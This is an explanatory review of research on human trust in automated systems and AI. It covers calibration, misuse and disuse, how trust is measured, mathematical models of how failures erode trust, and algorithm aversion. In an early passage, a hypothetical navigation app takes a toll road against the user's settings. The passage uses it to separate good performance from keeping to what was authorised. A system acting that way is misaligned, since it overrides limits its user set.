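# Trust in Automated Systems: How Bad Outcomes Erode It and Why Simpler, Less Efficient Actions Can Preserve It

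## What is calibrated trust in an automated system, and how is it measured?

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people decide when to leave work to a machine and when to step in. It grew out of human factors, the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how people operate equipment. Many of its early experiments put volunteers in charge of simulated factories. The same questions now arise with driver assistance, medical decision aids, chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps on someone's behalf). People who trust such a system too much miss its errors, and those who trust it too little do by hand, often worse, what it would have done well.

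*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review from which most later work takes its terms, gives real examples of both mistakes. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. By contrast, some operators in the paper mills that Zuboff described in 1988 rejected the automated controllers and lost any benefit they would have brought.

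### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system because they expect it to do its task well. The wording comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who were writing about trust between people. Reliance is the act of following the system's advice or letting it act without stepping in. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs and keeps to what the user authorised.

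Trust in a system differs from reliance on it, and both differ from the system's trustworthiness. A driver may trust her navigation app completely but ignore it on the way home because she has driven that road for ten years. A week later, in a strange city after dark, she may trust it little because it sent her to a closed bridge that morning, yet follow its every turn because she has no map and nowhere to pull over. The app's trustworthiness depends on how current its maps are and whether it follows her settings. If she has told it to avoid toll roads and it gets her there early by taking one, it has performed well but exceeded what she authorised.

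Researchers disagree about whether trust is closer to a belief or an action. Lee and See defined it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They left intention and behaviour out of the definition because other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, also change what people do, and a researcher who counts the action itself as trust would mistake the effects of those factors for trust. "Willingness" is slightly closer to action than "attitude", but it keeps their distinction between trust and reliance.

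### Misuse, disuse and calibration

Muir proposed in 1987 that the aim should be to calibrate trust rather than to raise it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of highly automated driving, gives a strict definition of calibrated trust, in which the user's trust corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance, and neither misuse nor disuse occurs.

The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying too much on a system, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a system that would have helped, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a smoke detector catches 99 fires in 100 and gives a false alarm on one in every 100 days without a fire. If a fire breaks out one day in a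 thousand, the owner hears about ten false alarms for every real one and eventually takes the battery out.

Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can lead to misuse and disuse, so what looks like an operator's poor judgement may result from a decision by designers or managers. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) apply the same terms to chatbots in *The User-In-Context Framework*, but argue that these terms explain only part of how people respond to chatbots.

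Automation bias, a form of misuse with its own literature, is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. It leads people to make errors of commission, when they act on bad advice, and errors of omission, when they do nothing because the system gave no warning, as on the Royal Majesty.

Lee and See tied these behaviours back to trust. Overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, leads to misuse; undertrust (they called it distrust) leads to disuse. The link is a tendency only, as the driver in the strange city shows. They also saw that matching one level of trust to one level of capability is not enough, and added two further properties:

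- Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. With poor resolution, a system could improve from 60% to 95% reliable and a user's trust would move by only a few points.
- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part or moment. Functional specificity means trusting a car's cruise control and doubting its lane-keeping. Temporal specificity means trusting the lane-keeping less when fog comes down.

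People's trust seems to show only partial functional specificity. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996), operators ran a simulated process plant in which parts of the automation went wrong. Their distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component elsewhere in the plant.

Lee and See sorted the evidence on which users can base their trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Trust that rests on only one of these can be fragile. A driver who judges the toll-road app only by arrival times would see its good performance but never learn that its process is bad.

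### A worked example: 100 recommendations

Suppose 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right, and a user says she trusts it 80%. Her stated trust matches the system's reliability, so she is calibrated on average. But she follows 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations (75%) and rejects 5 of the 80 right ones (about 6%).

Her behaviour does not match her own statement either, since she follows 90 recommendations out of 100. And her ten rejections gain her nothing. Call it a sound decision when she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice: she makes 75 plus 5, which is 80. She would have made 80 by following everything without looking. (This counts both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If the advice concerns drug doses, and taking a wrong one is far worse than ignoring a right one, her five catches could well be worth the five losses.)

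Here she is beside three other users, all of whom also state 80% trust:

| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Total followed | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 75 | 15 | 90 | 80 |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Follows 80 at random (on average) | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Tells the cases apart well | 78 | 2 | 80 | 96 |

The user who picks at random and the user who tells the cases apart both follow 80 recommendations, so their rate of reliance matches the system's reliability. But the first makes 68 sound decisions and the second makes 96. Average calibration, whether of trust or of reliance, does not capture this difference.

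A separate rating for each recommendation would show whether a user can tell right ones from wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time, someone who felt 95% sure of every right answer and 20% sure of every wrong one would average 80%, the same as someone who felt 80% sure of everything. How well users can tell the difference depends partly on the system. If it makes errors only in recognisable cases, such as handwritten rather than typed invoices, a user can learn to check those. If wrong recommendations look just like right ones, the best policy is to follow them all, as long as following a wrong one is as bad as rejecting a right one.

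### What questionnaires capture

Muir based her questionnaire on a theory of close personal relationships. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had argued in 1985 that trust in a partner rests first on predictable behaviour, then on a dependable character, and finally on faith that the partner will remain reliable in new situations. Muir applied these three stages to machines. In her four core questions, operators rate how far they can predict the machine's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how far they expect it to cope with future states of the system, and how much they trust it overall. They answer by marking a line that runs from "not at all" to "extremely high".

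The question about overall trust has held up better than the theory behind the questions on predictability, dependability and faith. Muir expected trust to depend first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. When she and Moray tested this, faith predicted overall trust best at the start and predictability best at the end, the reverse of what she expected. Jieun Lee rebuilt their simulated milk pasteurising plant for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. However, Lee analysed only nine operators, and at two of the four time points their answers on predictability and dependability were too closely correlated for the regression to separate them properly. Most people may not distinguish these components as the questionnaire does.

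Units are also a problem, because the worked example treated "80% trust" and "80% reliable" as points on the same scale. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) gives good reason to doubt that they are. In the study, 75 adults viewed a series of pictures. Then, in each of 40 trials, they were shown two pictures and picked the one they had seen before, while an automated aid recommended left or right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time for different groups. Participants marked their trust on a single line after every trial and filled in two longer questionnaires at the end, one adapted from Muir and Moray and the other from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000).

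In the 80% group, the final mark on the line averaged 73.8, while the same people's scores at the end of the same half-hour session averaged 55.9 on the Muir and Moray questionnaire and 54.1 on the Jian questionnaire. Their trust in the aid was close to calibrated according to the line, but about 25 points too low according to the questionnaires. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since the Jian questionnaire also asks whether the aid is deceptive or underhanded, which has little to do with how often it picks the right picture. All three measures rose with the aid's reliability, so researchers can use them to test whether trust follows reliability from one group to another, but not to determine whether a given amount of trust is right.

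### What behaviour captures

Advice-taking designs measure reliance directly. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each participant gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Of the 75 participants, 63 gave up a correct answer for the aid's wrong one at least once. This is automation bias on a small scale, but it is understandable, since they were working from memory and the aid was right at least 70% of the time. The design is weaker on trials where the participant and the aid agree from the start. Only five participants ever abandoned a correct answer that the aid had also recommended, and when the final answer matches both, researchers cannot tell whether the participant relied on the aid or on their own judgment.

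Intervention rates measure how often people override the system or take over from it. In the pasteurising plant, the operator could leave the pump on automatic or set its rate by hand. Jieun Lee found that trust ratings correlated at −0.48 with the number of manual pump actions and at 0.31 with the share of time on automatic. A correlation of 0.31 means that trust accounts for about a tenth of the variation in automatic running. Six of the nine operators never switched modes, which may partly explain the low correlation. Three ran the pump by hand throughout and three left it on automatic, so their choice of mode could not reflect changes in their trust between runs. Intervention rates also miss people who would have stepped in but did not notice the failure.

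Monitoring time is how long, or how often, someone watches the system work. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they watched it. But busy operators also watch a system less, however much they trust it, and careful operators may keep watching a system they trust because a rare failure would be disastrous.

### Why the two kinds of measure disagree

Lee and See drew on a model from social psychology to explain why people who trust automation don't always use it. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

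Self-confidence makes the link between trust and use even less smooth. Lee and Moray reported in 1994 that operators use automation when they trust it more than their own ability to do the job by hand, and switch to manual control when they trust it less. For example, on a 100-point scale, an operator with self-confidence of 50 would keep using the automation if a failure cut their trust from 90 to 65, but would switch to manual if their trust later fell from 55 to 45. A questionnaire would detect the larger drop, while a log of the controls would show a change only after the smaller one.

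Questionnaire scores and behaviour sometimes point in opposite directions. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) gave people a scale meant to measure complacency towards automation, then had them monitor a system of constant reliability. According to Lee and See, the high scorers caught 53.4% of the failures and the low scorers 18.7%. Lee and See conjecture that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. Whatever the explanation, a high score on such a scale is poor evidence that someone has stopped paying attention.

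### Two claims about outcomes and actions

One claim these measures help test is that bad outcomes erode trust more than good outcomes build it (negativity bias). A fall in trust ratings after a failure is only part of the evidence. It also matters whether people then follow less of the system's advice or step in more often, and whether their trust moves closer to or further from the level the system warrants.

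Simpler but less efficient actions can also preserve trust. An optimal action scores best on the system's own model of the task, whatever the observer expects. An explicable action matches what the observer expected the system to do. If a driver expects her navigation app to keep to the main road, that route is explicable, even if zigzagging through back streets is optimal because it saves four minutes. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it didn't harm the plant's overall performance. If the driver takes the zigzag for a mistake, she could trust the app less even though it got her home early.

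## How do successes and failures change trust over time?

Models of how trust changes from moment to moment go back to an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Volunteers ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, and could leave each one on automatic or control it by hand. They did 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. According to Yang and colleagues, trust rose mildly while the pump worked and fell substantially after each fault.

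### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray turned the ratings into an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, print in this form:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (total output divided by total input), F marks whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on performance and faults, and the three φs set how much carries over from the previous trial.

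In this equation, a fault can lower trust because it reduces the amount of juice produced and also simply because it occurred. The second effect fits Muir and Moray's finding that even harmless signs of incompetence lower trust.

The speed of recovery depends on φ₁ and φ₃. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fault immediately lowers trust by 3 points, φ₁ is 0.7 and φ₃ is zero. Ignoring the effect of performance, trust is 2.1 points below normal on the next trial, then about 1.5, then about 1.0. If φ₃ were −0.7 instead, the two terms would cancel and trust would return to normal on the next trial.

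Real operators' trust recovered gradually. In John Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the effects of both temporary and continuing faults spread over several trials. Lee, who was Moray's co-author, found that trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how people used the three automatic controllers. That is far more than the tenth that trust alone explained in Jieun Lee's later plant study, so a slow recovery of trust probably means a slow return to automatic control.

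Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms, and that anyone applying it elsewhere must first define what counts as performance and as a fault. The equation is also linear, so a fault lowers predicted trust by the same amount on the third trial as on the three-hundredth, and predicted trust can go beyond the limits of the scale.

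### Continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation

Yang and colleagues list three regularities in how trust changes: negativity bias, continuity and stabilisation. Continuity means that a person's trust at any moment depends heavily on their trust a moment earlier. Stabilisation means that an average person's trust settles as they keep using the same system.

The early evidence for negativity bias came from experiments in which failures were rare. Lee and Moray's operators met two faults in 50 trials. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave people about 20 successes with one or two failures, and trust dropped sharply after the failures. Perhaps those failures hurt because nobody expected them. Yang and colleagues checked this in their memory test, where the aid was wrong on up to 30% of trials. On a 0–100 scale, trust moved as follows:

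| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Failures still lowered trust more than successes raised it. Wrong advice lowered trust less when people had ignored it, and correct advice raised trust more when it saved them from a mistake than when it agreed with them. The aid's overall reliability had no detectable effect on how much trust changed after a single success or failure. The less reliable aid lowered trust more often, and trust in it ended at 56.6, compared with 81.6 for the aid that was right 90% of the time.

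This fits the definition of negativity bias, but it doesn't show that people weigh failures more heavily than they should. Suppose someone thinks the aid is right 75% of the time, and after each answer she moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards 100% if the answer was right or towards 0% if it was wrong. A right answer raises her estimate by 2.5 points and a wrong one lowers it by 7.5. She gives both outcomes the same weight, but the fall is three times as large as the rise because the wrong answer surprised her more. The falls in the table are also roughly three times the rises. To find out whether people give failures extra weight, researchers have to separate that weight from the effect of surprise.

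### A model that counts evidence

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) predicts trust from two running totals, α for evidence in the system's favour and β for evidence against it. Predicted trust is α/(α+β). (Formally, trust follows a Beta distribution with this mean.) Each success adds a fixed amount wˢ to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount wᶠ to β. These amounts differ from person to person.

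If a driver's totals for her navigation app are 8 for successes and 2 for failures, her trust is 8/10, or 0.80. In this example, a success adds 2 to its total and a failure adds 5, the same ratio as in one of Guo and Yang's illustrations. One good route would raise her trust to 10/12, or 0.83, while one bad route would lower it to 8/15, or 0.53.

If she has ten times as much history, with totals of 80 and 20, her trust is again 0.80, but a bad route only lowers it to 80/105, or 0.76. This is how trust stabilises in the model. She still needs ten good routes to get back to 0.80, because with more history each good route also raises her trust by less. If failures and successes had equal weight, she would need four.

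The model also gives the level at which trust settles. For a system that succeeds a fraction r of the time, it is

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1−r)·wᶠ)

With equal weights this comes to r, so trust becomes calibrated with long experience. With weights of 2 and 5, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.78, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 0.48. A person who does give failures extra weight ends up trusting the system too little, and more experience won't correct this.

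Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each spent about an hour in a simulation, steering four drones and checking images for threats while the drones raised imperfect alerts. Given each person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that, the model predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and Moray's equation had a typical error of 0.101, though this was a simplified version that used only the drones' record of success and failure. For most participants, the fitted weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes. This is better evidence of a negativity bias than the raw changes in trust, because the model already accounts for surprise.

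This pattern doesn't hold for everybody. Guo and Yang found "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated in ways the model couldn't capture, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low however the drones performed. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 51 participants supervising a robotic system. About 59% responded roughly equally to good and bad performance, 33% were pessimistic and 8% were optimistic. Negativity bias therefore described a large minority, which an average over all participants would hide. Researchers know less about people who use unreliable systems. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to sort people into types mostly used automation that was more than 70% reliable.

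### When an error tells people more than a success

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, March 2026) suggests that how much weight people give an error depends on what the error reveals. In its experiment, 200 people recruited online each completed 50 trials. On each trial they watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour an AI picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, earning a cent for each correct judgement, and learned the answer immediately. The colours were actually always equally numerous, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

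The AI was right half the time for everyone. What differed was how its confidence related to its accuracy:

| Condition | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
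| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to interpret an overconfident or underconfident AI about as well as one whose confidence matched its accuracy. They found an AI with reversed confidence much harder to interpret, and 44% of that group never learned to do it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with two quantities. Baseline trust, b, is how far a person trusts the AI regardless of its stated confidence. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how much weight they give to that confidence. The two combine on a scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, so that 50% is 0 and 80%, or four to one, is about 1.39):

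log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's confidence

After each trial, b changes by a learning rate multiplied by the gap between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and the accuracy the person expected. This gap already accounts for how surprising the outcome was, so a higher learning rate after errors means that errors change b more than equally surprising successes do.

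With the overconfident AI, baseline trust had a higher learning rate after errors (0.46) than after correct answers (0.29). With the underconfident AI, the rate was lower after errors (0.14) than after correct answers (0.51). The two rates were closer in the standard and reversed conditions.

The reason for the reversal is easiest to see when the AI reports 50% confidence. At the start, people took this to mean that it was right about 65% of the time. The overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it reported 50%, so people learned from its errors that they had misunderstood its confidence. They learned this from the underconfident AI's correct answers, because it was almost always right at that level. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal how the AI's confidence works.

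A simplified example shows how much the rates matter. Suppose a person thinks an AI that reports 50% confidence is right 80% of the time. (At 50% the confidence term is zero, so only baseline trust counts.) With the rates from the overconfident condition, one error takes her estimate from 0.80 to 0.73, and she needs five or six correct answers to bring it back. With the rates from the underconfident condition, one error takes it to 0.78 and a single correct answer restores it. If she learned at 0.46 from both kinds of outcome she would need three or four, so even in the overconfident condition more than half of the slow recovery comes from surprise. (It's tempting to apply the 0.46 directly to the 0.80, which would give a plunge to 0.43, but the rates act on log-odds.)

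In this experiment, negativity bias therefore appeared when errors showed that a system had overstated its reliability, and the bias reversed when successes showed that a system had understated its reliability.

This finding has limits. Baseline trust doesn't capture a person's whole response, since confidence sensitivity showed the opposite pattern, with a learning rate of 0.05 after the overconfident AI's errors and 0.55 after its correct answers. Participants also had only a cent at stake on each trial, and they estimated the AI's accuracy without ever letting it do anything for them. Such estimates are only part of being willing to depend on an AI. Someone who has just missed a flight because of her navigation app may weigh the evidence less fairly.

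### Early and late failures

Guo and Yang list the timing of a robot's errors as one influence on trust, citing an experiment by Desai and colleagues (2013) on robot failures and real-time trust. They expect a first failure to reduce trust substantially and a later failure, after more experience, to reduce it less.

Their own model only adds up successes and failures, so a single failure in 100 trials leaves trust at the same final level whether it happens on trial 5 or trial 95. The early failure causes a deep drop and a long period of low trust, while the late one barely lowers it. A questionnaire given only at the end would show no difference. But a user who is free to give up on the system might well do so during the early slump and miss the later successes that would have changed her mind.

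Lee and Moray's equation instead multiplies the remaining effect of a past fault by φ₁ on each trial, so by the end of a long session an early fault has almost no effect on trust, while a recent one still lowers it. An experiment could tell the two models apart by moving the same failure from early to late in the session and recording trust after every trial.

Trust seems to recover more slowly than it first grows. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), people rated their trust at each intersection of an automated drive. Their trust rose at first, fell when the automation made errors, and then rose again more slowly. Guo and Yang's model would produce this slower recovery even if drivers held no grudge, because they have gathered more evidence by then and each further success changes their trust less.

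### Damage that outlasts the errors

People often learn to trust an AI more when they see how its answers turn out (outcome feedback). An exploratory analysis in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found this overall trend, but when someone followed the AI and did worse as a result, their trust and the quality of their predictions both dropped on the next task.

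In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a 60-question betting game to see how long such damage lasts. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They found out immediately whether they had won. The questions had fictional premises because people had looked up the answers to real ones.

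In the control group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. A second group had the same AI, except that it got questions 11 to 15 wrong while reporting 70% to 100% confidence. It then went back to normal for the last 45 questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and made the correct decision 89% of the time, compared with 5 cents and 78% for the second group. For a third group, the AI instead gave five correct answers with very low confidence. That group's bets also fell, but much less.

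The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct decisions up to question 40 | Correct decisions after question 40 | Winnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 5.0¢ |
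| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error reduced bets only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. Five errors reduced bets about as much as nine did. The bottom three rows show that people largely relearned how to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones as the game went on, but their bets hardly changed.

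The bet that Dhuliawala and colleagues treat as a stand-in for trust in the AI is an imperfect measure of it, because people bet on their own decision. Someone who is sure that the AI is wrong should therefore bet the full 10 cents. A low bet shows that a person no longer feels able to tell when the AI is right, which is a loss of trust in its stated confidence more than in its answers.

This is compatible with Li and Steyvers, whose participants adapted well within 50 trials, because the AIs in the two studies behaved differently. Li and Steyvers' overconfident AI stayed overconfident, so people who became wary of it were right to stay wary. Dhuliawala and colleagues' AI recovered after a bad spell, which made continued wariness a mistake, but participants weren't told that it had recovered. People may be good at learning that a system is unreliable but slow to notice when it becomes reliable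 again.

"Lasting" is also relative here, since the whole game took 6.7 minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses, as with a search engine, might weaken both trust and mistrust.

### Does trust spread from one task to another?

A person may use a chatbot to check grammar and then to plan a trip. If it makes mistakes in the grammar check, she has to decide whether to let it plan the trip.

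Dhuliawala and colleagues tried a version of this by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and making the AI confidently wrong on only one type. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other, even though participants could see a label showing each question's type.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (February 2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied this with tasks closer to everyday use. Their 240 participants did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. A simulated assistant was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the picture trials. On each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer for them, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next one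 right.

People carried some of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher they estimated its accuracy at the end of one task, they estimated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Once the researchers accounted for that belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference, so its record seems to carry over through the impression it leaves.

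Within a task, people adjusted their trust in the right direction after each outcome, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating, prescribes. They can still lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success, because a more surprising outcome calls for a larger adjustment, and half of a large adjustment is more than half of a small one. But the finding seems inconsistent with the idea that people overreact to errors.

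People also let the AI answer more often when they thought it was more accurate, and less often when they were more confident in themselves. Biswas and colleagues separately estimated how belief in the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks and how it affected delegation, but combining the estimates gives a rough size for the overall effect. Suppose a bad first task leaves someone's belief 40 points lower than a good one would have. She starts the next task about 12 points lower, and if she would otherwise have delegated half the time, she now delegates about 45% of the time. This effect is modest, and ten trials of new evidence will reduce it.

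Biswas and colleagues consider any carry-over of trust between tasks irrational, since the tasks are unrelated. That standard seems too strict when a single system performs all the tasks. If a chatbot can't find a misplaced comma, its user has some reason to doubt the train times it gives. How much carry-over is right depends on how closely the system's abilities on different tasks are correlated, and in this experiment they weren't correlated at all.

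Muir and Moray's operators could confine their distrust to the faulty component. But a chatbot user sees the same window and name whatever she asks for, so she can't easily tell one component from another.

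## Which kinds of failure cost the most trust?

Users seem to lose more trust over some failures than others, although Lee and Moray's equation and Guo and Yang's model treat all failures as equal. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word looks much more foolish than one that misreads an obscure tax rule. How far trust falls depends partly on whether people think the failure shows that the system can't learn, is incompetent in general, was unlucky, or won't keep to its limits. Researchers have studied these possibilities with different tasks and scales, so nobody can yet rank them directly.

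### Machine error and human error

People sometimes abandon a machine over an error they would forgive in a person, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested it in five studies with a total of 2,367 participants.

In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. They used real application data to forecast how well past MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw each student's true result. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

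The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the group that saw no forecasts and 2.49 in the group that saw only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the group that saw no forecasts and 2.47 in the group that saw only their own, but the effect of seeing their own errors was not statistically significant.

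Hurt pride can't be the whole explanation. In another of the studies, people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, and watching the model still put them off it. The effect also appeared when people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which human forecasters made almost twice as much error as the model. In the larger of two airline studies, 1,036 people estimated how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right:

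| What participants had seen | Expected from the model | Expected from themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Their own forecasts | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| The model's forecasts | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| *Actual number* | *6.0* | *2.2* |

People who watched the model expected half as many perfect forecasts from it as people who had seen nothing, and they were still far too optimistic. Their trust in the model became more accurate, but they got worse at choosing between relying on it and relying on themselves. To choose well, they needed to compare the model's accuracy with their own, and a better estimate of the model's accuracy wasn't enough for that.

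The table also gives some reason to doubt that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from their own, since those who watched only themselves halved their expectations of themselves too. The double standard is clearer in the confidence ratings and the bets. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, but most of them bet on the human.

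One reason may be that participants thought people could improve. They rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. The worry that a fixed formula will keep making the same errors is reasonable, but participants in these studies couldn't learn from their mistakes during the betting round either, because they got no feedback.

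### A little control over the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could make limited adjustments to its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people forecast high school students' scores on a maths test after learning that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

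People were about as likely to choose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts a little or a lot. In a further study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles and 68% for 2. People with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. That is much smaller than the model's own error, so they kept most of the model's accuracy while having a little control over its forecasts.

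Giving people more control over a model can cancel out the accuracy gained by getting more of them to use it. In an airline version of the forecasting task, 77% of people chose the model when they could change ten of its 20 forecasts by any amount, compared with 47% when they couldn't change any. But their forecasts were no more accurate overall, partly because some of them made large changes.

Those participants knew the model's average error but hadn't watched it fail. In a fourth study, which came closer to restoring trust after a failure, 818 people made ten forecasts using the model, saw how they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. Dietvorst and colleagues report that those who had been allowed to adjust the model were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to use it again.

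### When people prefer the machine

People generally don't start out averse to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, though they acknowledge the evidence that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. The two findings are consistent, because in the 2015 studies people who hadn't seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, and seeing it perform changed this.

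High expectations may also explain why reliance drops so much after errors. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) attributes the drop partly to inflated expectations of accuracy and partly to doubts that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. Someone who expects 30 perfect forecasts out of 50 will be disappointed, so some of what looks like bias against algorithms may just be people lowering expectations that were too high.

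The way researchers describe the alternatives also matters. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that descriptions of the human and the algorithm change how competent each appears, which could produce aversion to the algorithm in one experiment and appreciation of it in another. If people choose between "a statistical model" and "an experienced doctor", their reactions may reflect their view of the doctor more than their view of the model.

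A more recent result contrasts with algorithm aversion. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (September 2026), 219 people judged a human expert who worked with AI support. When the expert failed, all three ratings of trust in the human fell, but none of the ratings of trust in the AI fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers didn't test whether the two effects differed, so this doesn't prove that people blamed the human more. The failure was also the human's, with AI in a supporting role, whereas Dietvorst's participants saw the model itself make errors. Still, the result suggests that people may blame an AI less when a person stands between it and the outcome.

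### Easy errors and hard errors

Failing at something easy can damage trust more than failing at something hard. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with the help of an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. In another, it erred either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones. People who had seen the aid err on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help.

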